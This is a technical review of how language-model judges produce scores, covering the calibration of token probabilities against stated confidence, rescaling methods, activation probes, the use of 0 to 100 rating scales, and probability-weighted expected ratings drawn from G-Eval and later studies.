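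The token probabilities were mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the top bin they averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of pairs. Stated probabilities in the top bin averaged 0.88, and A was better in 76% of pairs. Landesberg weighted every bin equally, regardless of size. Weighting by size would probably have made the token probabilities look worse, because most of them were in the two outer bins, where the gaps between the average probability and how often A was better were 0.29 and 0.37.

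The stated probabilities were also unreliable. A won 53% of the pairs with stated probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, but only 46% of those between 0.6 and 0.8. In a separate test, Landesberg asked the judge for 95% confidence intervals around its ratings, and only 74% of them contained the reference score.

The preference for stated probabilities goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had found that models trained only to predict text have well-calibrated token probabilities, but some studies suggested that later training on human feedback ruins this calibration. Tian and colleagues tested models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on factual questions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

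Some newer results, however, favor token probabilities over stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two on academic multiple-choice questions in African languages and English. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. The errors were about equal in English, but stated confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in both groups. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning is poor, and usually worse than their token probabilities.

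Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. They tested five open models on four sets of factual questions, for 20 combinations in total.

| | Calibration error | AUROC |
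|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the token probability after the bare question, but worse than the token probability in the original prompt. Changing the prompt also raised the average token probability from 0.149 to 0.732. The calibration error barely changed because the scores went from mostly too low to too high. In eight of the 20 combinations, the prompt determined which method had the lower calibration error.

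These token scores measure how likely the words of the answer were, so they are closer to GPTScore than to the probability of "yes". Choosing a letter from a list of options is more like answering yes or no. When the models did that instead, the prompt had much less effect for most models and never changed which method had the better AUROC.

In another test, closer to a judge's job, Kim and Kang gave the model an answer and had it state the probability that the answer was correct. The stated probability averaged only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones from another model. The two answers got the same probability in 46% of pairs, and the correct answer got a lower one in 22%. A number that looks like a sensible probability may therefore be of little use for choosing between answers.

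*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the two kinds of confidence are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated in one and badly in the other. How they relate inside the model is unclear. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer or a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

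Most of these studies use questions with a correct answer. Whether a story counts as well written depends on how good people require it to be, so neither method can be calibrated for that question until someone has set a threshold.

### Repairing the scale with human labels

A developer with some human pass-or-fail labels can correct the scores instead of choosing the better-calibrated method. *Temperature scaling* divides every log-odds value by a constant T:

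corrected score = sigmoid(L / T).

Dividing the log-odds by T is the same operation as changing the decoding temperature. The developer picks the T that makes the human labels most probable. With T = 4, log-odds of 3, 6 and 9 become 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, and the probabilities become 0.68, 0.82 and 0.90. The scores for the three stories, which were all close to 1, are now further apart.

Temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it cannot correct a judge that leans towards "yes". *Platt scaling* adds a constant:

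corrected score = sigmoid(aL + c).

A negative c lowers every score, which counteracts the lean. Both methods estimate only one or two numbers, so they don't need a large labelled sample. The correction may not work with another prompt, though. Kim and Kang found that a calibration map fitted with one prompt did not work with another.

As long as T and a are positive, the corrected score rises whenever L rises, so neither method changes the ranking. The developer gets a more meaningful cut-off, and perhaps a higher Pearson correlation, but best-of-n selection picks the same answer. The order can change if the developer fits a separate map for each group, such as poems and news reports, because the maps can shift one group's scores relative to the other's.

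To improve the ranking within a group, the correction needs information that the score lacks. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, have the judge write a rationale and a score, then use both to predict human scores. The rationale enters the regression as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Their version for comparing two responses is

p(first is better) = sigmoid(w·e + a log(p/(1 − p)) + c),

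where p is the judge's original probability, e is the embedding and w is a list of learned weights. Without the embedding, this is Platt scaling.

They also fitted a linear regression to predict ratings of single texts. On a set of summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, it reduced the mean squared error of the judge Prometheus from 6.346 to 2.626. The typical error (the square root) fell from about 2.5 points to 1.6, so the predicted ratings were much closer to the human ones. They were no better at ordering the summaries, since the Spearman correlation fell from 0.315 to 0.292. On a second set, of replies to instructions, the correlation rose from 0.152 to 0.244.

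The researchers trained the regression on 859 human ratings of the summaries. Even when trained on only 86 ratings, it had a lower squared error than the original judge. Anyone who has checked a judge against human ratings probably has that many already.

### What the probability leaves out

Before a judge produces its verdict, it computes thousands of internal values, or *activations*, and the yes-probability reduces them to one number. To test whether this loses information that would help find wrong answers, Gulati and Wunder had three open models solve maths problems and then judge their own solutions. They recorded the activations just before each verdict and trained a *probe*, a small neural network, to predict from them whether the solution was correct.

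They then compared how many of the errors a person would catch by reviewing only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The probe caught more errors than the yes-probability in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 on GSM8K, where reviewing 66 answers would catch about 39 of the 80 errors (48.7%) with the probe and about 21 (26.3%) with the yes-probability.

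Some of the smaller gains could not have been much larger. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of its answers wrong on MATH, a set of harder problems, so reviewing 5% of the answers could catch at most about 10.1% of the errors. The yes-probability caught 8.0%. The probe caught 10.1%, so nearly every answer it selected was wrong.

AUROC can hide such gains because it covers the whole ranking, while a reviewer with little time sees only the bottom of it. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the yes-probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 compared with 0.858), a difference small enough to be chance. But when only the lowest-ranked 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors and the yes-probability caught 30.8%.

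The comparison favours the probe because the probe was trained on about 7,000 labelled answers per test, while the yes-probability needs none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the yes-probability and other available signals. The probe may also have learned to detect the judge's assessment of a solution, which usually but not always matches whether the solution is correct.

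Probes were also less reliable on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained a probe on one set of problems and tested it on a second set, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the second set. The probability of "yes" beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and maximum solution length also differed between the two sets, so the different problems may not be the only cause.

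Some of the missing information can be read from the text of the solutions, without the activations. The researchers trained another detector on seven surface features of each solution, including length, number of digits and size of the final answer. For Llama on MATH, this detector had an AUROC of 0.771, even though it was trained on GSM8K, compared with 0.696 for Llama's own yes-probability.

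## What happens when the model writes a number from 0 to 100

A language model asked to rate a text from 0 to 100 can write any of 101 whole numbers, but models mostly use a few of them, and the number they choose depends on the scale as well as the quality of the text.

### From prompt to number

Most prompts explain the two ends of the scale. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) told judges that "0 is unusable and 100 is flawless" and asked them to reply with only the number. When they used a scale of 1 to 5 instead, they labelled every value, from "very poor" to "excellent". Labelling all 101 values isn't practical, so the prompt leaves the difference between a 72 and a 78 undefined. The standard prompt in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives only a minimum and a maximum, without explaining what either means.

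The judge may write its rating as one token or several. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that Llama 3 has single tokens for 99 and 100, while Gemma and Qwen write each digit separately. OpenAI's recent open models also have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models probably do something similar. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that when given longer and longer numbers, Anthropic's token counter added a token at the first digit and at every third digit after that.

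The way a model splits numbers can change the rating. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to its possible ratings of Maya's story:

| Rating | 82 | 85 | 88 | 90 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

If each number is one token, greedy decoding prints 90, the most likely number. If each digit is a token, the judge first picks 8 over 9, because numbers starting with 8 have a total probability of 0.55 and those starting with 9 have 0.45. It then picks 5 and prints 85, although 90 was almost twice as likely. A similar problem arises when a model can write the same answer with or without a space in front. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which each of these two forms has a probability of 0.25. The answer's total probability is 0.50, but greedy decoding picks another answer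 that has a single form with a probability of 0.40.

A program then has to find the number in the reply. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, looks for a rating from 1 to 5. It tries the last boxed number, then the last number in bold, the last in double square brackets, and a labelled score such as "rating: 4" or "4 out of 5". If all of these fail, it takes the last whole number between 1 and 5. This rule would turn "I'd give it a 4, despite 2 weak paragraphs" into a 2, and the mistake would not be counted as a failed reply.

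Some replies contain no usable number, because the judge wrote "somewhere in the seventies" or reached its length limit before giving a score. Kim and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens so that they would have room to give a score after reasoning. Other replies contain a number outside the permitted values. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, Qwen3.8-27B gave 671 such scores out of 8,400. Moving each judge's invalid scores to permitted values changed no average by more than 0.015 points.

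Parsing is rarely a serious problem with larger models and a strict prompt. Gondara and colleagues could parse at least 99.8% of replies from every judge in every format. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and could parse every reply in over 110,000 calls. Some of the essays were graded on a Brazilian exam scale that allows only multiples of 40 from 0 to 200. When a judge wrote 100, midway between 80 and 120, the program recorded 80.

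### How many of the 101 values judges use

Gondara and colleagues had three models rate the same 15,406 chatbot responses from 0 to 100, using greedy decoding. Each model used only 33 or 37 of the 101 values, and most of its ratings were multiples of five.

| Judge | Values used, 0 to 100 | Share on multiples of five | Effective levels, 0 to 100 | Effective levels, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 99.6% | 7.0 | 4.2 |
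| Qwen3.5-9B | 33 | 95.9% | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 33 | 74.7% | 8.2 | 3.8 |

The number of values used exaggerates how finely a judge grades, because it counts a rating that appears once the same as one that appears thousands of times. DeepSeek gave a single rating to 3,791 responses, and its four favourites (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70.2% of the total. *Effective levels* take this into account:

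effective levels = 1 / Σ f(v)²,

where f(v) is the share of texts that receive the value v. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen texts tie. For example, if a judge gives 85 to half the texts, 75 to 30% and 90 to 20%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives 2.6 effective levels. Three equally common ratings would give exactly 3.

By this measure, the 0 to 100 scale gave 7.0 to 9.9 effective levels, compared with 3.3 to 4.2 for the 1 to 5 scale. The longer scale has about twenty times as many values but gave only 1.7 to 3 times as many effective levels. The judges' preference for round numbers is only part of the reason. A judge that used all 21 multiples of five equally often would have 21 effective levels, so these judges also used some round numbers much more often than others.

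Effective levels also depend less on sample size. When the researchers kept only a third of the responses, the number of values DeepSeek used fell from 37 to about 28, but its effective levels stayed at 7.0.

A judge that avoids round numbers does not necessarily make finer distinctions. Nemotron used multiples of five least often, but its ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.53 with reference ratings from GPT-4, compared with 0.72 for DeepSeek and 0.71 for Qwen. Its ratings of 82 and 87 may be 80 and 85 with noise added.

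Older models also gave certain numbers more often than others. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 ratings of news summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 100. The ratings peaked at values such as 90 and 95, and few fell between 1 and 60. The researchers note that academic graders often ignore this lower range too, and that people also prefer round numbers. The most common rating can vary, and it was 65 in *CBEval* (2024), where models graded student essays from 1 to 100.

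A judge can be much coarser than this. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), models graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. On 15 essays that several graders marked, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, while another judge used values from 4 to 10. Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so it apparently assessed the essays but reduced each assessment to something like pass or fail.

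### Crowding near the top

Judges also tend to rate too generously. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The preferred responses averaged above 8 for most judges, but judges such as Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

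Many pairs tie because the ratings are so close together. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-4's preference, calculated from their results for two of the models.

| Judge and scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
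| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both models but helped only Llama. Llama's agreement rose by 11.1 percentage points and its disagreement by 4.3, so most of the new distinctions were in the right direction. InternLM's agreement rose by 17.4 points and its disagreement by 17.8, which is no better than breaking the ties at random. The ratings used short scales, and GPT-4's preferences are only a stand-in for human ones, but a scale of 0 to 100 could have the same problem.

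### Ratings that change from run to run

Sampled ratings also vary, and some judges in the same study were much more consistent than others. About 70 to 80% of repeated ratings from Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B matched the most frequent one, compared with only about 40 to 50% for Prometheus and Llama 8B. Selene and Prometheus were both trained as judges, so such training does not guarantee stable ratings.

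Lowering the temperature reduces this variation. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge rate the sycophancy of 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five ratings was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The ratings ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between the average rating and the intended level of sycophancy. This was an easy test, though, because the responses came from three widely separated levels and averaging five ratings removes much of the noise.

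Ratings can still vary at a temperature of 0, although in principle that setting should remove the variation. A provider's servers may process the same request slightly differently each time, and tiny numerical differences can change which of two almost equally likely ratings the model writes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed between repeated trials 13.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% at 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

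Marks for long texts can vary much more between runs. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave each of 60 physics essays a mark out of 20 several times at a temperature of 0. Only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs, and marks for the same essay typically varied by about 3 points. The rankings from different runs had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with one another but only about 0.1 with the human ranking, so averaging many runs would make the marks steadier but not much more valid.

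Replacing the judge model can change ratings even more. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian exam essays, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 0 to 1,000 scale. All the judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores, so differences in judge quality do not explain the gap. Switching to another version of a model shifted the average by up to 133 points, which a school could easily mistake for a change in its students' writing. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to correct most of the error that can be corrected this way. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update caught four of the five shifts.

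### How the choice of scale changes ratings

A developer might expect 4 out of 5 and 80 out of 100 to mean the same thing. Kim and colleagues tested this with 13 scales, keeping the responses, criteria and judge the same. They put all scores on a common range with the formula

normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The table compares GPT-5-mini's ratings as a judge on scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 100. The middle column gives the share of responses whose normalised score changed by more than 10 points.

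| Benchmark | Changed by more than 10 points | Average score, 0 to 5 | Average score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 5.0% | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.7% | 85.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 6.6% | 97.4 | 93.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 7.6% | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 9.2% | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| WritingBench (writing tasks) | 14.1% | 89.9 | 85.9 |
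| WildBench (real user requests) | 17.2% | 85.3 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 24.2% | 83.2 | 82.5 |

Rounding alone cannot explain these changes. Whole numbers from 0 to 5 are 20 normalised points apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves a score by at most 10. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Many of them are not visible in the averages. On IFEval, nearly a quarter of the scores changed by more than 10 points, but the average fell by only 0.7 because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out.

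When Kim and colleagues used a less familiar scale, from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which normalises to only 80 out of 100. On the 0 to 5 scale, its most common score was 5, which normalises to 100. The judge seems to choose a convenient number near the top without fully adjusting to the limits of the scale.

Telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum score made its scores depend less on the scale. On MATH-500, 64.8% of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed from the 0 to 5 scores by more than 10 points without this instruction, and 3.2% did with it. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is harder to tell when an open-ended answer is perfect.

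The effect of changing the scale also depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues compared the 0 to 5 scale with an awkward range from 0.74 to 1.48, and found that only 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores differed by more than 10 points, but 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's did. The order of systems was more stable than their scores. On MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini put eight response-writing models in the same order on all six scales compared. It may not order individual responses as consistently, because there is no averaging to remove noise.

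Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the rating scale on which language models agree best with people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers compared the average human and model ratings using the *intraclass correlation*, which falls if the two groups order the items differently or if one group's scores are consistently higher. The correlation was 0.853 for 0 to 5, 0.805 for 0 to 10 and 0.840 for 0 to 100.

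This is weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5 over 0 to 100. The difference is small, and the best scale varied by task. The 0 to 100 scale did best for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings (0.928, compared with 0.905 for 0 to 5), and the 0 to 10 scale did best on the chatbot answers in MT-Bench. Each task had only 25 items, so chance could account for some of these differences. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the scale rather than how many levels it had.

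Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of news summaries agreed best with human scores on a 1 to 10 scale. The average Kendall's tau was 0.428, compared with 0.339 for 1 to 5 and 0.383 for 1 to 100. Li and colleagues found that 0 to 10 was the worst scale for summaries from the same dataset, but they used the intraclass correlation, which measures whether the values match as well as their order. Tau measures only order, so both results can be true. The studies also used different models and prompts, so neither settles which scale to use for a new task.

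### Why developers still ask for a number

Despite these problems, verbal ratings have practical advantages. They work with any model that can write a number, even if its interface doesn't return token probabilities. People can also understand them without knowing how a particular judge's probabilities behave. A teacher who sees an essay with a rating of 45 can disagree with it, ask for a reason and compare it with the marks of similar essays. This kind of checking revealed that Haiku was writing detailed legal analyses but using only two grades.

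The model can also follow a *rubric*, a description of what each range of scores requires, when it chooses a number. For stories, 60 could mean that the plot makes sense but the writing is dull, and 80 could mean that the plot makes sense and the writing is vivid. This gives a competent but dull story a place on the scale, which a yes-or-no question does not. In tests by the research organisation RAND, giving automated graders a single rubric reduced their average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale.

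One reply can include separate ratings for several qualities, which costs less than asking about each in a new prompt, but the ratings can influence one another. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate four qualities of a summary in one reply, its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. Sunkavalli found that scoring each quality in a separate call halved this effect, but doing so removed the saving.

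Written ratings can also fall in the middle of the scale. Two of DeepSeek's four most frequent scores in the study by Gondara and colleagues were 45 and 65, whereas the yes-probabilities in Gulati and Wunder's maths tests were mostly saturated. The tasks were different, but a developer who wants a cut-off of 60 may find it easier to start with ratings that are already spread across the scale. The developer still has to consider which numbers the judge tends to write. If a judge writes only multiples of five, raising the cut-off from 61 to 65 changes nothing, while raising it from 65 to 66 rejects every text rated 65.

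## Averaging a rating over its token probabilities

To get an expected rating, a developer asks the judge for a number in the usual way. Instead of taking the written number, a program reads the next-token distribution at its position and calculates

expected rating = Σ r × p(r) / Σ p(r),

where r runs over the ratings on the scale and p(r) is the probability of the token for r. Suppose a judge rates two stories from 1 to 9:

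| | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Written rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Story B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.5 |

The expected rating puts A slightly ahead because the judge was more inclined to give it an 8.

The division matters when some of the probability is on tokens that are not ratings. If the judge puts 0.2 on words such as "The", the probabilities of story A's ratings shrink to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.08, and the weighted sum is only 6.08, lower than any rating the judge was likely to write. Dividing by 0.8 restores 7.6. The division assumes that replies beginning with those words would have led to the same mix of ratings.

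A yes-probability is the expected rating on a scale with only two values. If "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, the formula becomes

(0 × p(no) + 1 × p(yes)) / (p(no) + p(yes)),

which is the normalised score that Gulati and Wunder use.

A longer scale works like a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a text reaches each successive rating. The expected rating equals the lowest rating on the scale plus the sum of the probabilities of reaching each rating above it. Story A is certain to get at least 7, with a probability of 0.5 of getting at least 8 and 0.1 of getting 9, so its expected rating is 7 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 7.6. When a text easily meets the threshold for "yes", the probability of "yes" has little room to rise. On a longer scale, it may still be uncertain whether the same text reaches the next rating, so its score can still rise.

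### Finding the right token

The simplest version of the method generates no text. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) prompts the judge for a single digit from 1 to 5 and reads the logits of those five digits at the position where the answer would begin. Its program stops with an error if any of the digits is not a single token, and it records the five digits' total probability before renormalising. If a prompt is too long, the program cuts it from the start, which removes the opening of the article but keeps the rating criteria.

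When the judge writes a longer reply, the program has to find the score among other numbers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that judge images as well as text, gives the examples "Step 2" and "5 charts". Wang and colleagues looked for the format that their prompt specified. If it was missing, they took the last position where the possible ratings had a total probability above 0.5. If there was no such position, they gave the text the lowest rating, so a formatting failure could give a good answer a 1.

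Some ratings may also be missing from the list of tokens that an interface returns. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used a probability of 0.00001 for ratings missing from Gemini's list of 20 tokens. This makes almost no difference to the expected rating on a scale of 1 to 5, but on a scale of 0 to 100, a list of 20 tokens leaves out at least 81 ratings. If these have a total probability of 4% and are on average 30 points lower than the ratings on the list, the expected rating will be 1.2 points too high.

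### Numbers that take several tokens

The formula needs a probability for each rating, which is difficult to get if the model writes 85 as "8" followed by "5". The probability of 85 is then the probability of "8" multiplied by the probability of "5" after "8". An interface gives probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit that the model wrote.

In the earlier example, the judge's possible ratings of Maya's story ran from 82 to 95, and the expected rating is 87.6. If the judge writes one digit at a time, it starts with "8", and the distribution for its second digit covers only ratings in the 80s, which average 85.2. The distribution for the first digit gives the probability of "9", but not how that probability is split between 90 and 95. A first digit of "1" is even less informative, because it could begin 1, 15 or 100.

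A developer who runs the model locally can add each possible first digit to the prompt and read the distribution that follows, which takes about ten extra readings per text. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when a judge rated two responses in one reply, because the second rating depends on the first. They thought trying every possible first rating was feasible with a local model, but not through a paid interface, where the cost grows with the number of ratings.

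Averaging is easier on a scale where every rating is a single token. A scale of 1 to 9 usually works, since most models have a token for each digit. For more levels, letters can stand for the ratings, as in the 20-level scale that Kwok and colleagues used, and the program converts them back to numbers. But the judge may give some letters a higher probability regardless of the text. A scale of 0 to 100 requires a model with a single token for each number, such as Llama 3.

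Another solution is to have the judge write many ratings and average them. This works with any scale and any model, but it only estimates the expected rating.

### G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed weighting ratings by their probabilities as part of a method for judging summaries and dialogue replies. A language model acting as the judge receives a description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence, and writes a list of evaluation steps. The researchers add these steps to the prompt, followed by the text to be judged and a form that ends with "Coherence:". The judge fills in a rating from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

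The G-Eval paper gives two reasons for averaging. On some tasks the judge model gave nearly every text the same rating, such as 3 out of 5, so the ratings varied too little to correlate well with human scores. The judge also usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings for each text at a temperature of 1 and used the frequency of each rating in place of its probability. Frequencies from 20 samples are a rough substitute when texts are close in quality. For stories A and B above, the averages of 20 sampled ratings would rank the stories correctly only about 64% of the time. The true difference between them is 0.1, and reducing the standard error of the difference to half of that, 0.05, would take more than 350 samples per story.

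On SummEval, averaging improved the Spearman correlation with human scores for both judges:

| Judge | Spearman, written rating | Spearman, averaged | Kendall's tau, written rating | Kendall's tau, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (token probabilities) | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 (20 samples) | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

The gain was much larger for GPT-3.5, possibly because its probabilities were exact or because its written ratings were worse to begin with. For GPT-4, most of the gain was in relevance (from 0.511 to 0.547) and coherence (from 0.560 to 0.582), while fluency hardly changed. GPT-4's written ratings already had a higher correlation than UniEval's yes-probabilities (0.474), so averaging explains only a small part of G-Eval's lead.

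Kendall's tau fell for GPT-4, although its Spearman correlation rose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how tau treats ties. Suppose a judge orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, and ties the other 20. If the human scores have no ties, tau-b is 40/√(80 × 100), or 0.447. Suppose averaging then breaks the 20 ties and orders 12 of those pairs correctly. Tau-b falls to 0.44, even though the new distinctions are better than chance. Pairwise accuracy, with ties counting as half, rises from 0.70 to 0.72.

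### The mean compared with the most likely rating

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the mean of the distribution is a better score than its most likely value. They used four models as judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B) to evaluate pairs of responses from two benchmarks, RewardBench and MT-Bench. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs labelled with the better response. The researchers also used 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous.

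The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine the four judges with three types of prompt, replies with and without a written explanation, and five datasets (MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench). The same judges and responses recur across cases, so the 120 results are not independent. Two of the three prompt types show the judge both responses at once. The table gives the accuracy for pointwise scoring on a scale of 1 to 9, without an explanation.

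| Judge | RewardBench, most likely rating | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most likely rating | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Using the mean rating instead of the most likely one raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points for the three small judges and by 3 to 4 for GPT-4o. The gains were smaller when the judge explained its rating first, because explaining tends to concentrate the probability on one number. The gains were especially large in RewardBench's reasoning category, where Llama's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 81.9%. But the mean can't help if the distribution contains no useful information. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, Mistral was close to guessing with either score, at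 50.5% for the most likely rating and 49.1% for the mean.

Nearly all of the improvement came from ties. When two responses had different most likely ratings, those ratings were about as accurate as the means on the 9-level scale. When the most likely ratings were equal, the means still picked the better response about 70% of the time. The next table shows this for RewardBench, again without explanations, and also includes the mean rounded to a whole number.

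| Judge and scale | Ties, most likely rating | Accuracy of the mean on those ties | Ties, rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 9 levels | 17% | 72% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, 99 levels | 20% | 73% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 9 levels | 35% | 69% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 99 levels | 24% | 70% | 7% |

A tie counts as half a point, so getting 72% of GPT-4o's ties right raises accuracy on those pairs by 22 points. Ties make up 17% of the pairs, so overall accuracy should rise by 3.7 points. The actual gain was 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.1.

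Giving GPT-4o 99 levels instead of 9 did not reduce the ties between its most likely ratings. One reason is that it assigns higher probabilities to round numbers. On MT-Bench, when GPT-4o explained its ratings on the 99-level scale, a multiple of five had an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for a number one above or below it. The most likely rating is therefore usually one of a few round numbers, but the mean can fall anywhere between them.

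A developer who wants whole-number ratings can get most of this benefit by rounding the mean. On the 99-level scale, GPT-4o's rounded mean was 86.5% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 86.7% for the unrounded mean and 81.7% for the most likely rating. The longer scale did not make the unrounded mean more accurate. With 9 levels, its accuracy was 88.0% for GPT-4o, and for Llama it was 79.3% on both scales.

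### Other ways to use the distribution

The mean treats a small chance of a terrible rating and a large chance of a slightly lower one in the same way. Wang and colleagues also tested a risk-averse version, which subtracts a penalty for the part of the distribution below the mean m:

risk-averse mean = m − √(Σ p(r) × max(m − r, 0)²).

Story A has a mean of 7.6 and a penalty of 0.42, which leaves 7.18. Another story with a probability of 0.9 for 8 and 0.1 for 4 would also have a mean of 7.6, but its penalty would be 1.14 and its score 6.46. The larger penalty could be useful if the judge gives 4 a small probability because it may have detected a serious mistake.

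The improvement in the tests was small. On the 9-level scale without explanations, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench it rose by 0.2 points for GPT-4o and fell by 0.1 for Llama. A more extreme method, which scores each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, was less accurate than the mean but more accurate than the most likely rating. For Llama on MT-Bench, its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 71.9% for the most likely rating.

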